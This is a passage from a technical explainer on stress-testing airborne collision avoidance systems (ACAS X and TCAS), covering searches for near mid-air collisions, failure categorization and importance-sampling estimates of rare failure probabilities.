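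A three-aircraft failure had a different cause. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages to settle which one goes up and which goes down. With three aircraft, these pairwise decisions can conflict. For example, A might have to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each aircraft then receives one message to go up and another to go down. Usually only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others pass above and below. In the failures the search found, all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X told them all to fly at the same vertical rate. They approached each other without gaining any vertical separation, and in one example the NMAC came after 38 seconds.

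The developers already knew about this fault, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. Finding it again is still good evidence for the method, because the search had no information about how the coordination worked.

### Where one system fails and the other does not

When a new system replaces an old one, its developers also want to know whether it fails in situations that the old one handles. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for such cases by running two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. Both copies receive the same random seed at each step, so the aircraft fly identical paths as long as the two systems give the same advice. Once the advice differs, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different maneuvers.

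The final reward depends on both outcomes. Here R is the bonus for failure, d₁ is the miss distance with ACAS X, and d₂ is the miss distance with TCAS:

| ACAS X | TCAS | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | safe | R + d₂ |
| safe | safe | d₂ − d₁ |
| NMAC | NMAC | 0 |
| safe | NMAC | −R − d₁ |

The agent also receives the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulators. But the path with the highest total is not always the most likely one, because d₂ still counts when the search has found the kind of case it is meant to find. If the miss distance is in feet, one extra foot of separation with TCAS raises the total as much as making the path 2.7 times as likely. The search therefore favors cases in which TCAS succeeds by a wide margin.

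Lee and colleagues added a large penalty for paths on which a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory. The developers already knew that this could cause an NMAC and wanted to see other cases. Each search took three hours on one processor, so the 2,700 starts took about 11 months of processor time. They kept the ten best paths from each search and checked them for NMACs. Lee and colleagues also report the reverse experiment, in which TCAS was the system under test:

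| Outcome | NMACs | Starts they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

In one ACAS X failure, one aircraft climbs and the other descends toward each other's altitude, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both pilots to level off. At that speed, an aircraft covers 350 feet before its pilot responds and about another 300 feet before it is level, so the two cross in altitude. ACAS X then strengthens its advice in the same direction, which brings the aircraft back toward each other. TCAS gives no advisory in this encounter, and the aircraft pass safely.

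One of the TCAS failures involves three altitude crossings. The aircraft approach almost head-on at nearly the same altitude, and TCAS issues its advisories just as they cross. Obeying brings them closer, so TCAS reverses the advisories, but the aircraft cross again before the pilots respond. The reversed advisories then lead to a third crossing and an NMAC. ACAS X handles the encounter by acting slightly earlier and keeping the same advisories. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain this, since both systems must estimate the other aircraft's climb rate from altitudes rounded to 25 feet.

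### Why 28 against 39 is not a relative risk

Lee and colleagues were reassured that the search found more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, as earlier Monte Carlo studies had. But the results agree only on which system fails more. ACAS X has 28% fewer failures if one counts NMACs and 55% fewer if one counts starts (10 against 22). The two figures differ because the ten best paths from the same start are often not independent discoveries. The counts are also small enough that a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20 even if each start were equally likely to expose either system.

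These counts would not measure risk even if the search were larger. Each NMAC counts once, however likely its path is, and the penalty for disobedient pilots removes almost all failures of one kind. The comparison also excludes encounters in which both systems fail, although these add to each system's risk.

To measure the risks, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated large sets of encounters with both systems:

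| Encounter set | Encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS | NMAC probability, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻² | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 54% |

These probabilities are per simulated encounter, not per flight. The reduction depends on the mix of encounters and is largest in the set where NMACs are about a hundred times as common as in the others.

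In the LLCEM set, TCAS has about 218 NMACs per million encounters and ACAS X about 174. These totals don't determine how often only one system fails. If both fail in 160 encounters per million, only TCAS fails in 58 and only ACAS X in 14, a ratio of about 4 to 1. If both fail in 100, the counts are 118 and 74, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. ACAS X reduces the total risk by 20% in both cases, so even a perfect count of the one-sided failures would not give the relative risk.

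### Sorting by hand

A list of failures is more useful once an engineer knows which of them happen for the same reason. Lee and colleagues studied the NMACs from the ordinary searches and sorted them by hand:

| Group | How the NMAC comes about |
|---|---|
| Crossing time | The aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting to an advisory |
| High turn and vertical rates | A fast turn cuts the time available while another aircraft climbs or descends steeply |
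| Maneuvering against the advisory | A pilot flies the wrong way during the delay and only then complies |
| Sudden maneuver | Two level aircraft are about to pass safely when one of them accelerates toward the other's altitude |
| Coordination, three aircraft | All three receive conflicting messages |
| Limited space, three aircraft | One aircraft has to avoid another above it and a third below it |

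The groups overlap. The altitude crossing described above is in the "crossing time" group, but the turns and the earlier changes in climb rate also mattered. Lee and colleagues found that an NMAC rarely had a single cause, so another analyst could reasonably have grouped the failures differently.

### Sorting by readable rules

Sorting by hand was practical for the 43 NMACs from the ordinary searches, but stress tests of another ACAS X prototype produced a data set with 863. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) sorted these with a *grammar-based decision tree* in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*. A decision tree sorts items through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers that lead to each group serve as its description.

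The data set had 10,000 simulated encounters, including the 863 NMACs. For each encounter, it contained 77 quantities sampled each second for 50 seconds, covering the motion of the aircraft, the pilots' commands and the state of the collision avoidance software.

An ordinary decision tree tests one number at a time, such as the climb rate of aircraft 1 at second 34. It treats each encounter as a list of 3,850 separate numbers, so the same maneuver changes different numbers if it happens a second later. Grammar-based trees avoid this problem by using rules about whole time series. An "at some point" rule is true if its condition holds in at least one second, and an "at all times" rule is true if its condition holds in every second. For the drifting aircraft, a rule might be "at some point, the aircraft is more than 10 m too low".

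The grammar lists the building blocks of a rule and the ways they can combine. Rules can use "and", "or" and "not", compare quantities, and count how many seconds a condition is true. The grammar prevents meaningless comparisons, such as comparing a heading with a climb rate. A program can translate the finished rules into English piece by piece, for example as "at some point, the advisory is active and the pilot is responding".

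Lee and colleagues build the tree from the top down:

1. Put all the encounters in one group, with each labeled as an NMAC or safe.
2. Search the grammar for the rule with the lowest score.
3. Split the group into the encounters for which the rule is true and those for which it is false.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each part until all its encounters have the same label or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

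The grammar allows far too many rules to try them all. The version that worked best searches by genetic programming, which starts with random rules, swaps pieces between those that score well and replaces other pieces at random. A rule's score is

w₁I + w₂N

where N is the number of pieces in the rule, I measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The second term keeps the rules short enough to read. The mixing measure is the Gini impurity. If a fraction q of a group are NMACs, its impurity is 2q(1 − q), which is zero when all the encounters have the same label and highest when half are NMACs.

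In the published formula, I is the sum of the two impurities, regardless of the groups' sizes. Suppose one rule picks out 700 of the 863 NMACs along with 100 safe encounters, and another rule of the same length picks out only two NMACs. The impurities add up to 0.25 for the first rule and 0.16 for the second, so the second scores better. Standard decision trees weight each impurity by the size of its group, which would give 0.05 and 0.16, making the first rule the better one. If the program followed the formula exactly, this could explain why one of its categories contained only two encounters.

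With a maximum of four questions, the tree that Lee and colleagues present has 16 groups, of which six are NMAC categories. They describe three of them:

- Category 1: the aircraft keep their altitude separation for most of the encounter, then one accelerates rapidly toward the other. In the example, its climb rate spikes five seconds before the NMAC.
- Category 5: the aircraft cross in altitude early on, with no advisory active, and seem to be moving apart. ACAS X stays silent to avoid an unnecessary alert. The aircraft then maneuver back toward each other, and one pilot begins to comply with the advisory less than five seconds before the NMAC.
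- Category 6: the aircraft receive their advisories at different times and cross in altitude while the first pilot is still reacting.

Categories 1 and 6 closely match the hand-sorted groups "sudden maneuver" and "crossing time", which suggests that the tree sorts failures by differences that experts also consider important. Category 5 arises because ACAS X is deliberately designed to avoid unnecessary alerts.

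To test how well the rules separate NMACs from safe encounters, Lee and colleagues built trees on 70% of the data and applied them to the rest. Over 20 trials, the trees classified an average of 95.9% of the encounters correctly. Calling every encounter safe would be correct 91.4% of the time, so this accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The published averages for precision and recall imply that the trees recognized about 84% of the NMACs, and that about 28% of the encounters they labeled as NMACs were safe.

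The descriptions are therefore useful summaries, but they don't establish causes. A rule may describe a symptom, such as a late reversal of the advisory, that is common in encounters that have already gone wrong. The search for rules is also partly random, so a different run can produce different categories. To test whether a rule describes a cause, an engineer would have to change the condition in the simulator and see whether the NMAC still occurs.

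### Later ways of sorting failures

Corso (2021), in the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, searches directly for descriptions of disturbances that produce failures, rather than collecting failures first and describing them afterward. Each candidate description is a temporal-logic rule, and genetic programming improves the rules according to the failures they generate. A successful rule describes a set of failures and can also be used to generate more examples.

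Other methods keep the usual order but differ in what they treat as similar. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, first removes near-duplicates, which are failures separated by less than a threshold distance. The researchers set this threshold using about 100 scenarios they judged by hand. The method then turns each remaining failure into a sequence of events, such as the car braking or accelerating, and clusters similar sequences. Using both steps makes sense because a numerical distance is useful for finding small variations of one path but may not show that two different-looking crashes follow the same pattern.

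Recorded incidents can be used instead of simulated failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) finds recurring failure modes in the logs of autonomous systems without labeled examples. *World2Rules* (2026) learned 15 logical rules about runway collisions from 300 violation reports. One rule flags a collision when an aircraft is landing on a runway that another is crossing, and another rule covers landing on a runway where an aircraft is holding. The rules match recognized categories of runway incursion, so they do more to confirm that the method works than to add to what aviation experts know.

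*ProbeAgent* (2026) sets a stricter test for descriptions. It sorts AI agents' failures by a text that gives each failure's summary, cause, trigger, task stage and corrective action. It accepts a group's description only if the description fits every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. Otherwise the group remains unresolved. This test would reject a vague label such as "the aircraft got too close". But it compares failures only with other failures, so a description could pass and still fit many successful runs, which would count as errors in the trees for ACAS X.

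### Fix, accept or trade

The groups help developers decide what to do, because failures with the same cause usually need the same response. The coordination fault needed a fix, because the software gave the aircraft bad advice when they had room to avoid each other.

There was a case for accepting the failures that involved sudden maneuvers. Lee and colleagues thought it unlikely that any reasonable system could prevent these NMACs, because the pilot's five-second delay leaves too little time. Pilots rarely fly like this, and they argue that such maneuvers are even rarer than their model predicts. ACAS X also issues traffic alerts, which warn pilots about a nearby aircraft before any advisory, but the simulator does not model their effect on pilots.

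ACAS X could reduce the risk from sudden maneuvers by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary advisories. Too many of these make a system hard to use, and ACAS X does much better than TCAS here, with 52% fewer alerts and 46% fewer reversals in about 293,000 encounters. Because it alerts later, ACAS X fails in some encounters at high vertical rates where TCAS does not. To decide whether alerting later is worthwhile, a designer has to compare how often such encounters occur with how often earlier alerts would disturb ordinary flights.

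The same trade-off came up after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on January 29, 2025, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave its crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). But TCAS gives no resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground, or to a climbing one below 1,100 feet. The system worked as intended, because its designers set these limits to reduce nuisance alerts.

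The version of ACAS X for airliners has the same limits. Wagner reports that when the investigators lowered them to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90%. That figure does not account for the drawback, which would be additional advisories to pilots close to the ground. According to AIN, the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them.

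### The size of a group

If a search returns 500 failures in one group and five in another, an engineer deciding which group to examine first can't tell from these numbers which is more probable. If the drifting aircraft can fail by ending up 15 m too high as well as too low, both kinds of failure are equally likely. But a search that finds a sinking path first will use most of its remaining runs to improve it, and could return 500 sinking paths and no rising ones.

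*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. It counted a turn as a failure if the predicted length didn't match the turn's angle and radius. AST found failures in 4,394 of 5,000 runs, while Monte Carlo simulation found them in five of 5,000. Failures were therefore almost 900 times as common in the search as under the disturbance model. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only in minor details. Even after duplicates were removed, the number of distinct failures would still depend on which inputs the search had tried.

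The search settings can also determine which groups of failures appear, so an empty group may only mean that the tester steered the search away from it. The three-aircraft tests of ACAS X produced no failures from high turn rates, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how they arranged the starting positions. The penalty for disobedient pilots had a similar effect in the differential tests.

When the failures come from Monte Carlo simulation, each group's share of the failures estimates its share of the total failure probability. In the flight management test, there would have been only five failures to divide into groups, too few to estimate any of the shares well. Deployment logs can also be used this way if they record all kinds of failure equally reliably, but they contain only failures that have already happened.

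## Using the path to estimate a failure probability

A search makes failures far more common than they are under the disturbance model, so the share of its runs that fail is not the failure probability p. *Importance sampling* can correct for this if the tester knows exactly how the odds have changed. The tester draws runs from a *proposal distribution*, in which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for the changed odds.

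### Weighting each failure

Let L(x) be the density of a sequence of disturbances x under the disturbance model, and q(x) its density under the proposal distribution. The failure probability is the integral of L(x) over all failing paths, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = ∫ L(x) dx = ∫ [L(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from the proposal, in which each failing run counts as L(x)/q(x) and each safe run as zero. The tester can therefore estimate p as follows:

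1. Draw n runs from the proposal.
2. For each run that fails, calculate its weight, w = L(x)/q(x).
3. Add up the weights and divide by n.

If the proposal makes a certain failure a thousand times as likely as it really is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failure the disturbance model can. Some simple proposals don't meet this condition. If a sensor error always lies between −1 and 1, adding 0.5 to it gives errors between −0.5 and 1.5, and a failure that needs an error of −0.7 can no longer occur. For bounded disturbances like this one, Lipkis and Agogino suggest choosing a distribution by hand, such as a truncated normal.

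The system under test can remain a black box. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows that the importance weight is a product with one factor per time step. Each factor is the density of the disturbance under the disturbance model divided by its density under the proposal. Everything else in the simulator behaves the same way under both distributions, so it cancels out. However, the tester needs to be able to set the disturbances directly, which a search over random seeds does not require.

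### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the failure distribution, which has density L(x)/p on failing paths. Every run drawn from it fails and has weight L(x) divided by L(x)/p, which is p, so a single run would give the exact answer.

Testers can't use this proposal directly, because writing down its density requires p, but they can approximate it. Its peak is the path that AST searches for, so AST finds where a good proposal should be centered. AST doesn't find the shape of the distribution around that path, so testers usually use the disturbance model itself, shifted so that its center lies on the path.

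Biondini tries this on the earlier example of getting at least 85 heads in 100 coin tosses. With a simulated coin that comes up heads 85% of the time, about 540 sequences are enough to estimate the probability to within 10%. With a fair coin, it would take more than 10¹⁴ sequences.

### From ten trillion runs to 770

The most likely failure path for the drifting aircraft loses 3 m at each of the five steps. The proposal therefore draws each drop from a normal distribution with mean 3 m instead of zero, and keeps the standard deviation of 1 m. If D is the total drop, the weight of a failing run is

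w = exp(22.5 − 3D)

The average total drop is now exactly 15 m, so half the runs fail. A run that only just fails has a weight of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the weight falls by a factor of about 20 with each further meter of drop.

The variance of a single run's contribution, divided by p², is

e^(β²) Φ(−2β)/p² − 1

where β = 6.71 is the distance to the nearest failure. This comes to about 7.7. Averaging n runs divides it by n, so a relative error of 10% takes 7.7/0.01, or about 770 runs. Monte Carlo simulation needs 10¹³. At a millisecond per run, importance sampling reduces the computing time from about 320 years to less than a second.

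Finding the path takes many more runs than using it. Lipkis and Agogino used 100,000 runs for their tree search over random seeds on this problem. The total is still about a hundred million times smaller than the number of runs Monte Carlo requires.

The table shows what happens if the tester moves the mean by the wrong amount:

| Mean drop at each step (m) | Runs that fail | Relative variance per run | Runs for a 10% error |
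|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monte Carlo) | 1 in 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |
| 1 | 1 in 260,000 | 290,000 | 29 million |
| 2 | 1.3% | 126 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 7.7 | 770 |
| 4 | 98.7% | 90 | 9,000 |
| 5 | over 99.999% | 140,000 | 14 million |

The estimate in the last row is poor even though nearly every run fails. The average run falls 25 m, but drops between 15 and 16 m account for 96% of the failure probability, and this proposal produces such a drop only once in 40,000 runs. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, make the general point that causing more failures does not by itself give a better estimate than Monte Carlo simulation.

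Another option is to leave the mean at zero and make the gusts more variable, which needs no search. For the aircraft, this works better than Monte Carlo simulation, although Biondini warns that it is typically worse in more than one dimension. Tripling the standard deviation of the gusts gives a 10% error with about 760,000 runs. But the advantage shrinks as the number of gusts grows. If the same failure probability came from 50 gusts instead of five, even the best choice of standard deviation would need about 8 × 10¹⁰ runs, while moving the mean to the most likely path would still need 770.

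### A failure that never turns up

Now suppose the aircraft also fails if it ends up 15 m too high. The failure probability doubles to 1.97 × 10⁻¹¹. A tester who knows only about the sinking path uses the same proposal as before, with a mean drop of 3 m at each step.

Under that proposal, the aircraft has to finish 30 m above its average final altitude to fail on the high side. That is 13.4 standard deviations, with a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴¹ per run, so in practice every failure the tester sees is a low one. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 9.85 × 10⁻¹², half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 2.8%. More runs would reduce the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

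The estimator is still unbiased because failures on the high side, though very unlikely to be sampled, have weights of at least 2 × 10²⁹ and so contribute the missing half of the average. If one such run appeared among a million others, the estimated "probability" would be at least 2 × 10²³. The true variance per run is 1.7 × 10¹⁹, but the variance calculated from the sample is about 10⁻²¹, because the sample contains no failures on the high side, which account for almost all of the true variance.

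The size of the error depends on how likely the missed failure is:

| Altitude gain that counts as failure (m) | True failure probability | Typical estimate | True variance per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 15 | 1.97 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

In the first row, the search has stopped at a local maximum, since rising by 14 m is more likely than sinking by 15 m. The estimate is 20 times too low. In the last row, the missed failure is so improbable that ignoring it does no harm, but the true variance is extremely large there too. So even a tester who knew the true variance could not use it to tell a harmless omission from a serious one.

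*Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives cases in which centering the proposal on the most likely failure, as identified by large deviations theory, provably performs badly. This was the accepted advice, and in many problems it reduces the variance by many orders of magnitude. In some of the counterexamples, the variance falls more slowly than that of a naive estimator as the event becomes rarer. In others, it rises or is infinite. In all of them, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

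The aircraft with two limits is one of the cases where the variance rises. With both limits at 10 m, the true variance per run is about 2 × 10⁸. Moving them to 15 m raises it to 1.7 × 10¹⁹, even though failure becomes much rarer.

Arief and colleagues prove that the sample can also fail to reveal this error. They consider a single standard normal variable that fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and a proposal centered on γ. (The aircraft's total drop, measured in standard deviations, is such a variable, with γ = 6.71 and k = 1 when both limits are 15 m.) As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But unless the number of runs also grows exponentially, the estimate approximates the probability of the upper failure alone, and the relative error calculated from the sample is small. They call this a "systematic under-estimation" and warn that general-purpose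 methods for black-box systems are prone to it because nobody can check that the proposal covers every important failure.

### One component for each known path

If the tester knows both failure paths, the repair is simple. Before each run, toss a coin to choose between a proposal centered on the low path and one centered on the high path, and use the chosen one for the whole run. The weight of a failure is then

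w = L(x) / [½ q_low(x) + ½ q_high(x)]

The denominator is the density of the whole mixture, whichever component the run came from. For the aircraft with two 15 m limits, the relative variance is again 7.7 per run, so 770 runs are enough to estimate the doubled probability to within 10%. Glasserman and Wang fixed their own examples similarly, by giving explicit weight to the less likely paths that the standard method neglects.

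Lipkis and Agogino (2023) extend the mixture to any number of paths found by AST. They point out that the tester has to keep the same path for the whole run. If the tester tossed the coin again at every step, most runs would mix downdrafts with updrafts and end up far from both limits. Only one run in 16 would have all five gusts pushed in the same direction.

Biondini describes a variant in which the tester decides in advance how many runs to draw from each proposal. The *balance heuristic* then weights each proposal most heavily where it produces the most samples, which is equivalent to using the combined density in the denominator, as above. Averaging separate estimates from the two proposals works much less well, because each estimate has to cover the whole failure probability, including the part from failures that its proposal almost never samples.

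Another precaution is to include the unaltered disturbance model in the mixture. At each time step, Lipkis and Agogino draw the disturbance from this model with probability ε, and otherwise from the shifted version. No single step can then multiply the weight by more than 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the weight for the five-step aircraft can't exceed 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Without this precaution, it would have no upper limit.

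This limits the error that an unknown failure can cause in the estimate, but it hardly helps to find the failure. To fail on the high side, the aircraft would usually need all five gusts to come from the disturbance model and then carry it up 15 m by chance. The probability of both is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per run. The estimate would still be half the true value, and nothing in the sample would show the error.

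So the repair depends on knowing all the failure paths that matter. Arief and colleagues give a method for finding them, using what the rare-event literature calls *dominating points*. For normal disturbances, each dominating point is the most likely failure in its own part of the failure set, and one is enough if the whole set is convex. Their procedure is:

1. Run an initial set of simulations and train a neural network to separate the failures from the safe runs.
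2. Adjust the network's threshold until the region it labels as failure contains the entire true failure set.
3. Find the most likely point in that region.
4. Draw a flat surface through the point, at right angles to the line from the center of the disturbance model, and set aside everything beyond it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on what remains until nothing is left.
6. Estimate the probability of the region with a mixture centered on all the points found.

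Step 4 describes the case of independent standard normal disturbances. The method estimates the probability of a region larger than the true failure set, so it estimates an upper bound on p. If the network is poor, the bound is loose but still valid.

The guarantee in step 2 depends on the strong assumption that making a failing run's disturbances more extreme always causes another failure. If it holds, any run milder than a known safe run is also safe, and the network may leave out only points shown to be safe in this way. The assumption holds for the drifting aircraft, since a stronger downdraft never helps. It is doubtful for collision avoidance, where a sharper turn by the other aircraft may take it out of danger or trigger an earlier advisory.

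### A learned policy in place of a single path

A proposal built around one path is useful for only one starting state, so Lipkis and Agogino (2023) replace the path with a *failure policy*, a neural network that takes the current state and returns the disturbance that best leads to a likely failure. They train it by reinforcement learning from randomly drawn starting states. To estimate p, they run the simulator again and draw each disturbance from a distribution centered on the policy's output for the current state, mixed with the disturbance model as before.

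Because the policy takes the state as input, the proposal can adapt during a run. If the first gust lowers the aircraft by only 1 m, an optimal policy would spread the remaining 14 m evenly over the other four steps, at 3.5 m each. A fixed path would keep adding 3 m per step.

They tested the method on a simple landing problem. An aircraft starts at a random distance from the runway's center line, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and then drifts sideways in ten random steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. It fails if it lands more than 1 from the center line on either side, and the controller again corrects nothing. The exact failure probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so Monte Carlo simulation would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ runs for a 10% error.

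Lipkis and Agogino trained the policy for 25,000 episodes and then drew 10⁷ runs with ε = 0.05. The estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low, with a reported standard deviation of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. This is much better than Monte Carlo, which would almost certainly have produced no failures in 10⁷ runs and so an estimate of zero. The policy also learned both kinds of failure, steering the aircraft off the left or right side depending on where it started.

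But the reported standard deviation is probably much too small. The published algorithm changes only the gusts and draws the starting position from its ordinary distribution. The starting position contributes slightly more than half of the variance in where the aircraft lands, so in a typical failure the aircraft starts about 0.53 from the center line. This is more than five standard deviations out, and only about one run in ten million starts that far away. Even if the failure probability from every starting position were known exactly, averaging it over 10⁷ random starts would give a standard error of about three times the true probability, or nine times the reported standard deviation. The reported figure is small because most samples contain hardly any of the distant starts that lead to most failures.

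The tester can fix this by also drawing the starting position from a proposal and including it in the weight. If the proposal has one component for each side of the runway, centered on the most likely failing start and gusts on that side, about 840 runs would give a 10% error in this problem.

A failure policy can also miss a failure mode. Lipkis and Agogino note that if two failures are possible from the same starting state, even an optimal policy leads only to the more likely one. This matters little in the landing problem, where nearly all failures start well to one side. But the aircraft with limits above and below always starts in the middle, so the policy would lead to only one of the limits, and the estimate would again be half the true value.

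Lipkis and Agogino have also used a failure policy on ACAS sXu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance software for small drones. The disturbances were the pilots' turns, climbs and accelerations, and a failure meant two drones coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. With the policy choosing the disturbances, 97% of runs ended in failure. This rate shows that the policy is good at causing failures, but it is not a failure probability. A high failure rate also doesn't guarantee a good proposal, as the aircraft with a mean drop of 5 m shows.

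### Why unfinished learning gives low estimates

Lipkis and Agogino found that partly trained policies consistently led to underestimates of the failure probability. The estimates are still right on average over repeated experiments. But if most of that average comes from a few very large weights, nearly all experiments contain none of them and give estimates that are too low, while a rare experiment gives one that is far too high.

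Suppose a search has found that the aircraft fails if it loses 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0 m, but has not yet found the more likely path that spreads the loss evenly. A proposal centered on this path still makes half the runs fail. But the most likely failures, which lose about 3 m at every step, are far from its center, so they turn up rarely and have large weights. The relative variance per run is about 9 × 10¹³, hundreds of times that of Monte Carlo simulation. With 10,000 runs, the estimate would typically be less than a tenth of p.

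When this kind of error occurs, a handful of runs often carry most of the total weight, so a tester should check the largest weights as well as the estimate. This check does not detect a failure mode that the proposal never reaches.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work out how many runs a given proposal needs. The number depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the failure distribution is from the proposal. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a path's density in the failure distribution and its density in the proposal, averaged over the failure distribution. If the divergence is K, the proposal needs roughly e^K runs, provided that the logarithm doesn't vary too much around its average. With far fewer runs, the estimate is likely to be too low.

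For Monte Carlo simulation, K is −ln p, so the rule gives 1/p runs, or about 10¹¹ for the aircraft. For the proposal centered on the best path, K is 1.9, so the rule gives about seven runs. With that many runs, each method's estimate begins to have the right size. Reducing the error to 10% takes more runs.

### Why long runs make the weights unstable

The weight is a product with one factor for each disturbance, so small errors in the proposal compound over a long run. For example, suppose the aircraft flies for more steps and the failure limit moves out so that p stays the same. The search has found nearly the right path, but its drops are alternately 0.5 m too large and 0.5 m too small. These errors cancel in the total drop, so half the runs still fail.

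| Steps | Runs for a 10% standard error, exact path | Same, path off by 0.5 m at each step | Runs by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, path off by 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 770 | 10,000 | 23 |
| 50 | 770 | 2 × 10⁸ | 3,400 |
| 100 | 770 | 6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 million |

With the exact path, the number of runs needed for a given standard error does not depend on the length of the run, but the slightly wrong path multiplies it by about e^(T/4) for T steps. At 100 steps, importance sampling with the slightly wrong path has a larger standard error than Monte Carlo simulation. This agrees with Delecki and colleagues, who write that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions but that a well-designed proposal can reduce it.

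The numbers in the last column are much less alarming. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the variance is a poor measure of accuracy when the weights have a long tail, because it depends mostly on weights so rare that they hardly affect a typical estimate. By their rule, the required number still grows exponentially, like e^(T/8). They also warn against judging convergence by the sample variance, because a sample that is too small will probably lack the largest weights.

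Most theory in this area concerns proposals close to the best available one. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study proposals that are not necessarily optimal, because good ones are hard to construct in practice. Proposals built after a search with a limited budget are normally of this kind. A real system also adds difficulties that the aircraft doesn't have. Its failure set may have a complicated shape, and a shifted copy of the disturbance model can match the peak of the failure distribution but not its spread or the dependence between disturbances.

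When learning is incomplete, the least trustworthy part of the confidence interval is its upper end, which a safety case needs. Lipkis and Agogino suggest taking the upper limit from ordinary Monte Carlo runs instead, even if none of them fails. For 10⁷ runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on p. This limit doesn't depend on the search, but in the landing problem it is nearly a million times higher than the importance sampling estimate.

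Lipkis and Agogino (2025) call importance sampling's sensitivity to the proposal a severe limitation, and note that more disturbances and longer runs tend to make it worse. They keep the reinforcement learning search but replace the weighted average with a Markov chain method, which starts from the path AST finds and estimates the logarithm of p instead of p.

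## Sampling the whole range of failures

In 2025, Lipkis and Agogino introduced a Markov chain method that draws runs from the failure distribution, so it gives the tester a varied set of failures as well as a probability. A Markov chain here is a series of simulated runs in which each run either repeats the previous one or is an altered copy of it.

### A chain that starts at the AST path

The tester supplies the disturbance model and a failing path from AST. The chain then repeats these steps:

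1. Add a random change to each disturbance in the current path, drawing the changes from the disturbance model.
2. Simulate the altered path. If it is safe, reject it.
3. If it fails and is more likely than the current path, accept it. If it fails and is less likely, accept it with a probability equal to its likelihood divided by that of the current path.
4. After an acceptance, record the altered path and continue from there. After a rejection, record the current path again.

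In the long run, the chain visits each failing path it can reach in proportion to the path's likelihood. The tester doesn't need to know p, because step 3 uses only the ratio of two likelihoods. But the chain has to start at a failure, and if that failure is very unlikely, the early runs won't be typical of the failure distribution. AST solves both problems by supplying a failing path near the peak of that distribution.

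For the drifting aircraft, the chain accepts only about 6% of altered paths, so many recorded runs are repeats. If the same failure probability came from 50 gusts instead of five, the chain would accept only one altered path in several thousand. The tester would then have to make smaller changes or alter fewer gusts at a time.

### From failing runs to a probability

Every run in this chain fails, so counting failures can't give p. Lipkis and Agogino instead estimate p with *path sampling*, a technique from computational physics that connects ordinary runs to failing ones through a gradually increasing penalty.

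Suppose we multiply the likelihood of each run by e^(−κd), where d is the miss distance and κ is the strength of the penalty. At κ = 0, this leaves the disturbance model unchanged. As κ grows, safe runs count for less and less, until only failures remain. The total of the penalized likelihoods falls from 1 to p, and its logarithm falls at a rate equal to the average miss distance under the current penalty. Adding up the whole fall gives

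ln p = −∫ (average miss distance at penalty κ) dκ

with κ running from zero to infinity. A separate Markov chain for each κ estimates the average miss distance. These chains also visit safe runs, which they penalize instead of rejecting outright.

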